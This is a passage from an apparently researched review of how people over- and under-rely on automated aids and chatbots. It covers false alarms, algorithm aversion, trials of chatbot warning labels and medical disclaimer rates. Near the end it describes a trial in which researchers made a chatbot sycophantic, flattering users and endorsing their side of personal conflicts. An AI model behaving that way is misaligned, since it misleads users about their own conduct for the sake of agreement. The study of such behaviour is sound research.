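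The review's conclusion doesn't fit specific warnings well. The pilots who saw updated confidence had fewer stalls, and Wang and colleagues' participants used the aid more appropriately when they knew its reliability. Both studies appeared before the review. They measured stalls and readiness to treat a target as hostile, not the omission and commission errors on which the review bases its conclusion, so they don't contradict it directly. But employers care about stalls, and an employer who expected nothing from instructions would not have given pilots the information that reduced them.

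The review's sentence also covers training in which people experience failures, and there it is misleading. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found fewer omission errors after training with missed alarms, and the later Berlin experiment with 88 students found fewer commission errors after an early false diagnosis. Even if the true effects are smaller than these experiments suggest, it is hard to say that such training prevents nothing.

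The more successful interventions all give users reason to doubt some of the aid's outputs more than others, whether through a weak spot, a low confidence figure or a remembered false diagnosis. An instruction to verify everything applies equally to every output, and most of the checks it requires will find nothing wrong.

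## Experiments on distrust after errors

The Berlin students who received a false diagnosis early in a session checked AFIRA more thoroughly afterwards but kept using it. In other experiments, people who had seen an aid make mistakes stopped using it, even though it was better at the task than they were. So seeing errors can prevent misuse, but it can also cause disuse. Which happens depends partly on what people can do about their doubts.

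### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed each of their students at Cameron University about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma, for three quarters of a second each (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). About half of the slides contained a soldier, who was sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well camouflaged. The researchers told the students that a computer program scanned every slide for contrasts that suggested a human being. The program displayed "present" or "absent", and the students gave their own answers.

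In one experiment, researchers told students that their automated aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in the next 200 slides. The students expected about 14, or 93 percent accuracy. Other students, who got the same general warning but were told that they would see a previous participant's answers, expected about 46 errors, or 77 percent accuracy.

These expectations changed with experience. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) report three studies with the same kind of slides. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after watching it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Skitka's flight-simulation students underestimated their aid's reliability after using it, and may have gone through the same change.

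Students who knew why the aid might err were the exception. They trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An aid can err for the same reason whether it is good or bad. For example, a program that looks for contrasts might mistake a patch of shade for a soldier once in 200 slides or 50 times. Somebody who could recognize such patches could use the explanation to decide which answers to doubt, but three quarters of a second leaves little time for that. The explanation probably made errors seem less alarming without helping students identify them.

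### Rejecting an aid that makes half as many errors

In another version of the task, students saw the aid's answer only after recording their own. After the last slide, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to use their own answers or the aid's to earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 percent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues in 1999, in which 67 percent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

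Anyone who ignores an aid with half their error rate can expect to make twice as many errors as they would by following it, but at 50 cents an answer, the loss is small. A student who is wrong on 20 percent of slides would make two errors in ten, and the aid would make one, so relying on herself would cost her an average of 50 cents.

Some students may have thought relying on themselves was worth the loss. One wrote that it seemed more "fair" for the reward to depend on her own performance. In one experiment, 17 percent of students with an automated aid and 44 percent of those with a human aid gave moral reasons of this kind for relying on themselves. Nearly a quarter of students in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which is closer to the usual meaning of distrust.

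It is unclear whether higher stakes would change the result. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in these experiments, but they also suggested that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat, where the stakes are highest. They cited interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off. Students rejected the aid less often when the researchers showed them its superior results after each slide, at the end, or both.

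The same task led to misuse when the aid gave its answer first. *A Framework of Automation Use* and *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describe an experiment in which 91 students judged the slides with no aid or with one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Aided students repeated the aid's error with a probability of 0.27 when it was wrong, and contradicted it with a probability of 0.13 when it was right. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

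Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people tend to misuse an aid if they see its answer first and to disuse it if they have already committed themselves. Timing may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in the kind of choice students made. In one, students could decide on each slide whether to follow the aid. In the other, they chose once between all of their own answers and all of the aid's. A student might reject the aid in that single choice and still find its advice useful on a slide that was hard to see.

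The finding that misuse was more common also depends on how one counts. With an aid that is right on 90 of 100 slides, these probabilities imply that the student would make about three errors by following wrong answers (misuse) and 12 by rejecting right ones (disuse). Her total would be 14 or 15, compared with ten if she always followed the aid. With an aid that is right on 60 slides, she would make about 11 errors through misuse and eight through disuse, far fewer than the 40 she would make by always following the aid. The calculation is rough, because the researchers estimated the probabilities using signal detection theory and averaged them over all three aids. Still, it shows that a person can be more likely to follow a wrong answer than to reject a right one and yet make more errors through disuse, because a good aid gives many more right answers than wrong ones.

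### How false alarms teach people to ignore an alarm

Faults are usually much rarer than the soldiers were in the slides, and as the chemical-plant example showed, most alarms can then be false. Suppose a similar detector checks a machine 10,000 times and a fault is present 1 percent of the time. It detects 95 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the checks on a healthy machine. The probability that an alarm is real is

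(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

An operator's first six alarms have about a 35 percent chance of all being false, and her first ten have a 17 percent chance. But an alarm still raises the probability of a fault from 1 percent to 16 percent, so it may well be worth checking. If she ignores every alarm, she avoids 495 unnecessary checks but misses 95 faults.

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more faults. The second column below assumes such a setting, which detects 80 percent of faults and gives false alarms in 1 percent of checks on a healthy machine.

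| In 10,000 checks | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 95 | 80 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 45% |
| Chance of a fault when there is no alarm | 1 in 1,882 | 1 in 491 |

An operator who answers fewer than 84 percent of the sensitive detector's alarms will catch fewer faults than one who answers every alarm from the less sensitive detector. In that case, the less sensitive detector may be safer.

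Researchers call the habit of ignoring an alarm after many false ones the "cry wolf" effect. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) retells the story of a prisoner who knew that the prison's motion detector often gave false alarms and deliberately set it off while escaping. The guards assumed that it was another false alarm and responded slowly, and he got away. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which publicizing an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect.

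Misses mainly harm the operator's other work, as in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues. In Meyer's terms, false alarms should reduce compliance with alarms, and misses should reduce reliance on the absence of an alarm. Several researchers have tested how separate the two effects are.

### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley argued that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centered with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for faults, which occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm sounded for every fault but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm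 gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect.

As Meyer's distinction predicts, the misses made students in that group distrust the alarm's silence but did not make them hesitate when it sounded. They noticed 95 percent of the faults that the alarm missed, evidently because they were watching the gauge. When the alarm did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect alarm.

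False alarms did more harm. Students in that group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling faults from normal readings than students with no aid. They also did worse on the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, with an average tracking error of 243, compared with no more than 131 for students with a perfect alarm or none. Because their alarm never missed a fault, they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that the false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

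Another possible explanation for the joystick errors is that students were reading the difficult gauge before the alarm sounded. The alarm in this group sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student could be almost certain that within seconds she would have to decide whether an alarm was real. Reading the gauge in advance made sense even if she trusted silence completely. Dixon and colleagues mention this possibility, along with distraction from the noise and a general loss of trust. When the alarm stayed silent, these students correctly reported no fault 92 percent of the time, practically the same as the 93 percent among students with a perfect alarm.

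Earlier eye-tracking evidence gives the researchers' view some support. In a simulation of flying drones, frequent false alarms drew people's attention toward the gauges and away from their other tasks. But they too may have been preparing for the next alarm. The detector in the worked example sounds in only about 6 percent of checks, so an operator would gain little by preparing for each alarm. An experiment with alarms that rare would be a better test of whether false alarms make people distrust a detector when it is silent. The answer would not change the finding that false alarms did more damage than an equal number of misses, although the experiment behind it had only eight students in each group and excluded one student.

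### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people reject an aid after seeing it err comes from forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, each with between 206 and 1,036 people. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and used real applications to forecast each student's performance in a business degree, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

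The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups before asking them to choose between the model and themselves:

- One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, with the correct answers.
- Another made its own 15 forecasts and saw the correct answers.
- A third did both.
- The fourth went straight to the choice.

Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of the truth.

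Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses her own bad choice of route but stops trusting her GPS when it makes the same mistake.

Overconfidence in one's own forecasts cannot fully explain this distrust. In one study with 354 participants, the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, and people who had seen the model perform still turned away from it. Expectations may have contributed. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", but nobody can forecast a student's career precisely from an application form, so anyone who saw 15 of the model's forecasts would have seen many errors.

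The design also explains why seeing errors had such a different effect than in the Berlin experiments. AFIRA's users could open the gas-flow readings if they doubted a diagnosis and then accept it if it was right. Dietvorst's participants had no way to check a forecast and had to choose one source for all ten, so they could act on doubts about the model only by rejecting it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up paper by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

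### Algorithm appreciation and the recent meta-analyses

In apparent contrast, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, according to the summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". Such effects are often measured by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice. If she guesses 100, hears 200 and changes her answer to 140, the weight is 0.4.

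The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not first watched the algorithm make errors, and people in Dietvorst's experiments were also more willing to use the model if they had not seen it perform. The studies also made different comparisons, and a person may give an algorithm's advice more weight than a stranger's but still give her own opinion the most weight. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field, who have more reason to trust their own opinion.

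Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found that attitudes toward AI vary. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded slightly less favorably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. It also found that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 results measured behavior, and a low opinion of AI is weak evidence that people won't use it. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) combined 468 results from 82,751 people and also found that customers respond less favorably on average when firms use AI agents.

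Another meta-analysis, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, tried to explain why some experiments find aversion to AI and others appreciation. Lu and colleagues analyzed 163 studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise preferred humans. This helps explain why people might welcome a program that detects fraud but resist one that gives therapy. But these meta-analyses mainly compare AI with people, which is a separate question from how people respond after seeing an aid make errors.

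Remedies for algorithm aversion seem to have a modest effect. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an overall effect of 0.23 on reducing people's avoidance of algorithms. Reducing avoidance is an improvement only if people should be using the algorithm more. The explanation given to the students in Dzindolet's study would count as a success by this measure, even though it also increased reliance on poor aids.

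### When to expect distrust and when to expect over-reliance

Researchers have suggested several conditions that tip people toward disuse or misuse, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

People tend to use a decision aid less after seeing it make errors. Dietvorst and colleagues randomized whether participants saw the model perform, so seeing its performance caused their loss of confidence. It is less certain that people forgive machines less than they forgive each other. In Ross's experiment, participants searched videos of an office building with help from what they believed were human or robotic teammates. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with that teammate if they thought it was human. A speculative explanation is that they expected more of a person in a task that involved recognizing people and bombs.

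An aid's errors seem to reduce trust more when the task is easy. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit warnings, notes that dependence on an aid may vary with how obvious its errors are. It cites a 2006 experiment by Madhavan and colleagues that found that users lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they can easily do themselves. Such an error is easy to notice, and it suggests to users that the aid may be no good at harder cases. That inference is often mistaken, since a program can fail on a picture that people find easy and still find soldiers that they overlook.

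People who are more confident in their own ability also tend to disuse automation more, though most of the evidence is correlational. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days, with each part of the plant under manual or automatic control. How much people used the automation depended on how they rated its ability compared with their own. They rarely switched after a failure, so a loss of trust need not change behavior if someone has already settled on a way of working. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues found high disuse of both a supposed human adviser and an automated one in an X-ray screening task. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment.

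There is fairly direct evidence that a heavy workload makes misuse more likely. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, people relied too much on an automated monitoring system when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. By the cost rule, some of this reduction in checking may be sensible.

It is harder to show that people misuse an aid more when its errors are rare. A person who has never seen an error has less reason to check, and the Berlin students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one failure. Yet in the 1993 experiments, people overrelied on both a system that was correct 56 percent of the time and one that was correct 87.5 percent of the time, as long as reliability stayed constant. They monitored better when reliability alternated between the two levels. In the camouflaged-soldier task, misuse exceeded disuse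 whether the aid was right 60 percent of the time or 90. Neither study, however, tested an aid that fails as rarely as once in a thousand cases.

These conditions fit the results reasonably well, but researchers mostly identified them by comparing experiments with different tasks, aids and measures. A direct test would give everyone the same aid and count both the wrong answers they follow and the right ones they reject. It would randomize whether people see the aid's errors, how busy they are, and whether they can check an answer before deciding, since those who cannot check can act on their doubts only by rejecting the advice. Without such a test, nobody can say whether people will trust an aid too much or too little when the conditions conflict, as they do for a busy expert who has just seen an aid make an obvious mistake.

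## Randomized trials of warnings on chatbots

The flight-simulation and Berlin experiments had no unwarned group, but researchers can easily include one when they test warnings on chatbots. ChatGPT's interface displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Researchers can show one group a chatbot's answers with such a line and another group the same answers without it.

### Medical students and the standard warning

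Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The students then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that disagreed with their choice and explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the warning, which was displayed prominently with the feedback.

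Students changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3 percent without it. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a change in the two groups, was 1.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. If unwarned students change 15.3 percent of their diagnoses, the limits of that interval correspond to roughly 8 and 32 percent among warned students, so the warning could have halved or doubled the number of changes. The best estimate is that the warning had little or no effect, but a trial of 186 students is too small to conclude that warnings fail.

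Kıyak and colleagues suggest a floor effect, in which the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their trust. They cite the average weight of advice, which was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. But a student with only two diagnoses to choose from either keeps her answer, for a weight of 0, or switches, for a weight of 1, so the average weight is the share of diagnoses that changed. In much of the research on advice, people give numerical estimates and can move part of the way toward the advice. A student whose confidence in her diagnosis dropped from 90 to 55 percent would still keep it and score 0. The low average may therefore reflect the form of the question as much as a low opinion of ChatGPT.

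A rate of 15 percent could also still have fallen somewhat. If the students' rate really was near the lowest it could go, the trial provides little evidence about people who trust chatbots more.

The choice of cases also limits the trial. Each case deliberately included signs of both diagnoses, so neither was clearly wrong, and the trial can't show whether students who switched were misusing the aid or whether those who refused were neglecting good advice. Rereading an ambiguous case can't show which diagnosis is right, so students had little reason to follow the warning's instruction to check. In terms of the cost rule, d was close to zero.

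One result weakly suggests that the warning affected students' thinking. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those who weren't warned (p = 0.059). This difference could easily be due to chance.

### Counting good and bad advice separately

To distinguish misuse from disuse, a trial needs questions with correct answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people online in the United States. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers selected the advice at random so that about half was bad.

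One group saw only the advice, and a second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The reason given was that the chatbot might not know the user's full context. This disclaimer is closer to an instruction to check than ChatGPT's own warning is, but the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could check the advice only by thinking the problem through again.

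Bo and colleagues counted only the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees has no decision to make. They then calculated three figures, in which "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot:

- Relative LLM reliance is the share of good advice that people follow.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that people reject.
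- The appropriate reliance ratio is the share of good advice that people follow, divided by the share of bad advice that they follow.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often and cannot tell them apart. Suppose participants who see plain advice on the logic questions initially disagree with 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice. At the rates in the trial, they would follow 66 of the good pieces and 56 of the bad ones, a ratio of about 1.18 (the published figure, from unrounded data, is 1.17). With the disclaimer, they would follow 71 good pieces and 44 bad ones, a ratio of about 1.6.

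| Logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Appropriate reliance ratio | Right decisions in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 110 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 127 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 114 |
| Answer only implied | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 121 |

The last column adds the good advice followed to the bad advice rejected. It is useful because the ratio alone can mislead. Someone who followed only ten of the good answers and five of the bad ones would have the best ratio of all, 2.0, but would make only 105 right decisions.

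On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have reduced misuse without increasing disuse, as a warning should. This is the most favorable result for a general warning in any of these trials, but it is not a strong one. The ratio improved significantly (p = 0.04), but of its two parts, the change in rejecting bad advice was borderline (p = 0.05) and the change in following good advice was not significant (p = 0.2). The researchers also compared this ratio between groups twelve times, with one comparison for each of three interventions on the logic questions and three for each on the jars. Only this comparison was significant. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 46 percent of the time. The true figure is lower because the nine tests on the jars reuse the same answers, but the result still needs to be replicated.

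Participants who saw the disclaimer did not end up with significantly more correct answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0 percent to 46.1 percent after the advice. It would have reached 62.1 percent if everyone had followed the advice when it was right and kept their own answer when that was right. Rejecting bad advice counts as a success even if the participant's own answer is also wrong. Most first answers were wrong, so many of these successes left participants with their own wrong answer.

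### Why the disclaimer did less for the jars

For the jars, a participant could move any distance toward the advice, so Bo and colleagues defined reliance in three ways: moving at all, moving more than halfway, and adopting the advice almost completely. The ratio was higher with the disclaimer than without it under each definition (1.17 against 1.07, 1.38 against 1.32, and 1.91 against 1.45), but none of these differences was significant. Participants who saw the disclaimer gave the advice less weight overall. Under the strictest definition, they rejected more bad advice (0.79 against 0.68) but also followed less good advice (0.39 against 0.47), and only the increase in rejecting bad advice was significant.

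This looks like the indiscriminate caution in the chemical-plant example. A plausible reason is that people can check the chatbot's answer more easily on a logic question than on a photograph of a jar of beans. A participant who rereads a logic question can sometimes see where the chatbot's argument goes wrong. A participant looking at the photograph can question the chatbot's arithmetic but cannot count the beans hidden in the middle of the jar.

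The other two interventions changed the advice itself. One highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability, using strong red below about 37 percent and pink between about 37 and 61 percent. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose each word, not whether the conclusion is true. A model can assign a low probability to one of two harmless synonyms and a high probability to a false number. Participants who saw the highlighting rejected more bad advice on the logic questions, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. On the jars, they were significantly less likely than the plain-advice group to adopt good advice in full (0.30 against 0.47), and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

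The other intervention gave the reasoning and left the participant to work out the answer. For the jars, it omitted the last step of the calculation. Participants rejected more bad advice, 0.43 against 0.15 when any movement counted as reliance, but followed less good advice, 0.67 against 0.91. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as people who saw it in full. Some probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort, since the bonus for correct answers was at most 26 cents and people earned seven cents on average.

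The disclaimer was the simplest of the three interventions and did about as well as either of the others. This may reflect the weakness of the other two more than the strength of disclaimers, since neither did much to help people identify bad advice. Specific warnings must also do this to work.

### Misinformation and flattery

Many people ask chatbots questions that have no single correct answer. For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had Americans read a one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. After a one-minute word puzzle, the readers rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory. Whether the article's byline named ChatGPT or a human author, its readers agreed more with its position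 than people who had read about a retiring radio host.

The first experiment had 603 people in six groups, one of which saw ChatGPT's standard warning after the article. The warning had no detectable effect on how much the article influenced readers. The researchers calculated that the data were almost six times as likely if the warning had no effect as under the alternative they tested. The warning also did not significantly lower trust in AI-generated information, but the evidence for this was close to uninformative, with a ratio of only about 1.6.

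Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce biased and false claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but had no detectable effect on the article's influence. The second experiment tested a longer passage on 620 people and had similar results. A short correction after the article did reduce the article's influence. It said that some of the article's arguments were misleading and summarized the criticisms of the theory. People who received both the passage and the correction were not detectably different from people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

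The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, and the warning passage reduced it by 0.25. Only the correction's effect was significant (p = 0.07 for the warning), but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that only corrections work. A correction also requires somebody who already knows what is wrong with the text, and a person who has just asked a chatbot a new question has nobody to provide one.

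Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a much larger trial, with 2,610 people. Each participant used a chatbot to discuss a real conflict they had with another person. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users, by instructing it to treat the user's behavior as justified. They randomly assigned participants to see no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

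The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two made participants see the chatbot as less trustworthy and less objective, but participants remained about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them.

The strongest banner had practically no effect on participants' intention to make amends, but it may have slightly weakened their belief that they were in the right. That belief fell by 0.09 standard deviations. The change wasn't statistically significant, but its interval extends to a reduction of 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. Ratings of the chatbot's objectivity fell by a similar amount, 0.11 standard deviations, and that change was significant.

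Writers also seem to tolerate faults they have been warned about. In a follow-up experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers warned some writers about particular distortions, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1 percent of their AI-written paragraphs, and none of the warnings changed this rate significantly. Writers can check such paragraphs without an outside source because they know their own opinions. The researchers suggest that writers may knowingly accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. If so, the warnings had no significant effect because they contained no information that would change the writers' decisions.

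The last two trials tested warnings that named a particular fault, but these did little better than general ones. They applied equally to everything the chatbot wrote, unlike the confidence display that helped pilots in icing conditions. A user who knows that a chatbot tends to flatter people still has to work out whether she was in the right in a given case.

### Where the effect of a warning is lost

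Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people deal with false answers from AI. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies for an organization to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This is a fair reading, but it adds little independent evidence because only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning or disclaimer, and those three are the trials by Kıyak, Bo and Spearing and their colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues are more optimistic about telling users where an AI tends to fail, as Cabrera and colleagues did.

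More usefully, the review separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured the other two directly. When a warning leaves reliance unchanged, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Spearing and Ibrahim and their colleagues did measure trust, and found that their longer warnings lowered it without changing reliance, a result that Lee and See's account allows.

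In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some checked regardless of the question and others trusted the chatbot by default. The decision to check depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots. The experiment did not include a warning, but if checking is mostly habit, a one-line notice would have to change that habit to work, and the people most likely to heed it may be those who already check.

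Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) were already largely aware that AI makes mistakes, and they rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly. They preferred wording that told them to do something, such as double-check for accuracy. But people may like an instruction without following it. Skitka's students were told to verify every directive and still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

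Some evidence favors disclaimers. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on a chatbot's wrong guidance in a classroom. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, call the research inconclusive. They cite *Always Check Important Information!*, a set of three experiments on AI-written science texts, as evidence that disclaimers may have minimal effects, but also an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional. Disclaimers may be better at prompting a single, immediate action, such as contacting a professional, than at improving people's judgment of an answer.

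### Seeing the same warning every day

A notice that appears under every conversation may lose its effect as people see it again and again, which is called habituation. These trials were too short to show how serious this problem is. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants saw their banner during a single chat. Bo and colleagues suspect that the benefit of a fixed disclaimer would not last and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best, but they did not test this.

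*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out how to measure such changes for an algorithm that people use repeatedly. The effect at time t splits into two parts:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here τₜ is the total effect on people who have used the algorithm all along, δₜ is the immediate effect on people who first encounter it at that point, and Δₜ is the part of the total effect due to earlier exposure.

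The same division would work for a warning, but it takes three groups. Suppose that after three months, people who have never seen a warning follow 60 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers, people who see one for the first time that day follow 50 percent, and people who have seen it every day follow 58 percent. The immediate effect is a reduction of ten percentage points, but habituation cancels eight of them, so the total effect is a reduction of two. Researchers would need all three groups to find that the warning works on new users and then wears off. If they left out the third group, they would conclude that the warning succeeds, and if they left out the second, they would conclude that it fails.

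With habituation, people may follow the algorithm more often, or they may follow it equally often but learn to do so when it is right. In the second case, repeated exposure helps them. A trial therefore has to record separately how often people follow good advice and bad advice at each stage, as Bo and colleagues did for a single session.

The closest evidence on repeated use concerns an assistant's track record rather than a warning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, people were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. There was only limited evidence that reliance grew from trial to trial. In final trials without feedback, models reversed the beliefs of people with low initial confidence 89 percent of the time in one experiment, and of people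 with high initial confidence 44 percent of the time in another. The Berlin students became more careful after a failure, but they could not overlook it because the alarm stayed red. A chatbot's errors usually come with no such signal, and users can't learn to be more careful from errors they never discover.

### How often chatbots still give medical disclaimers

A chatbot can warn users through a notice in the interface or a disclaimer in the answer itself. The common belief that disclaimers in answers have almost vanished comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, in which Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, 12.4 percent from 2023 models, 7.5 percent from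 2024 models and 0.97 percent from 2025 models.

For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about 26 percent of mammograms and skin images. Even if the other three gave none, the average for the four would be around 10 percent. The 1 percent figure for written questions does match the individual results.

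The measured rate of warnings depends even more on what counts as a warning. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, not advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues counted such advice when they put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised consulting a medical professional, and all four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent symptoms.

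These results are compatible because by 2025 models had largely stopped including statements of their own limits in answers to medical questions, but still regularly recommended seeing a doctor. The referral is probably more useful to a patient than a statement of limits, since it gives her a next step and varies with her symptoms. But it is not a warning that the explanation above it may be wrong.

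Other counts vary widely with the models, the questions and the definition:

- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports explicit disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, 76.8 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 60.0 percent of Claude's. Sharma and colleagues had found very few from late-2024 versions of GPT-4o on other images.
- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* covers newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8 percent of answers to written questions but in only 28 percent of answers about images.

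The figure of 1 percent of answers covers only one narrow kind of medical disclaimer, in models from early 2025 that the researchers reached through programming interfaces instead of the apps that patients use. It therefore doesn't show how often chatbots now give medical disclaimers.

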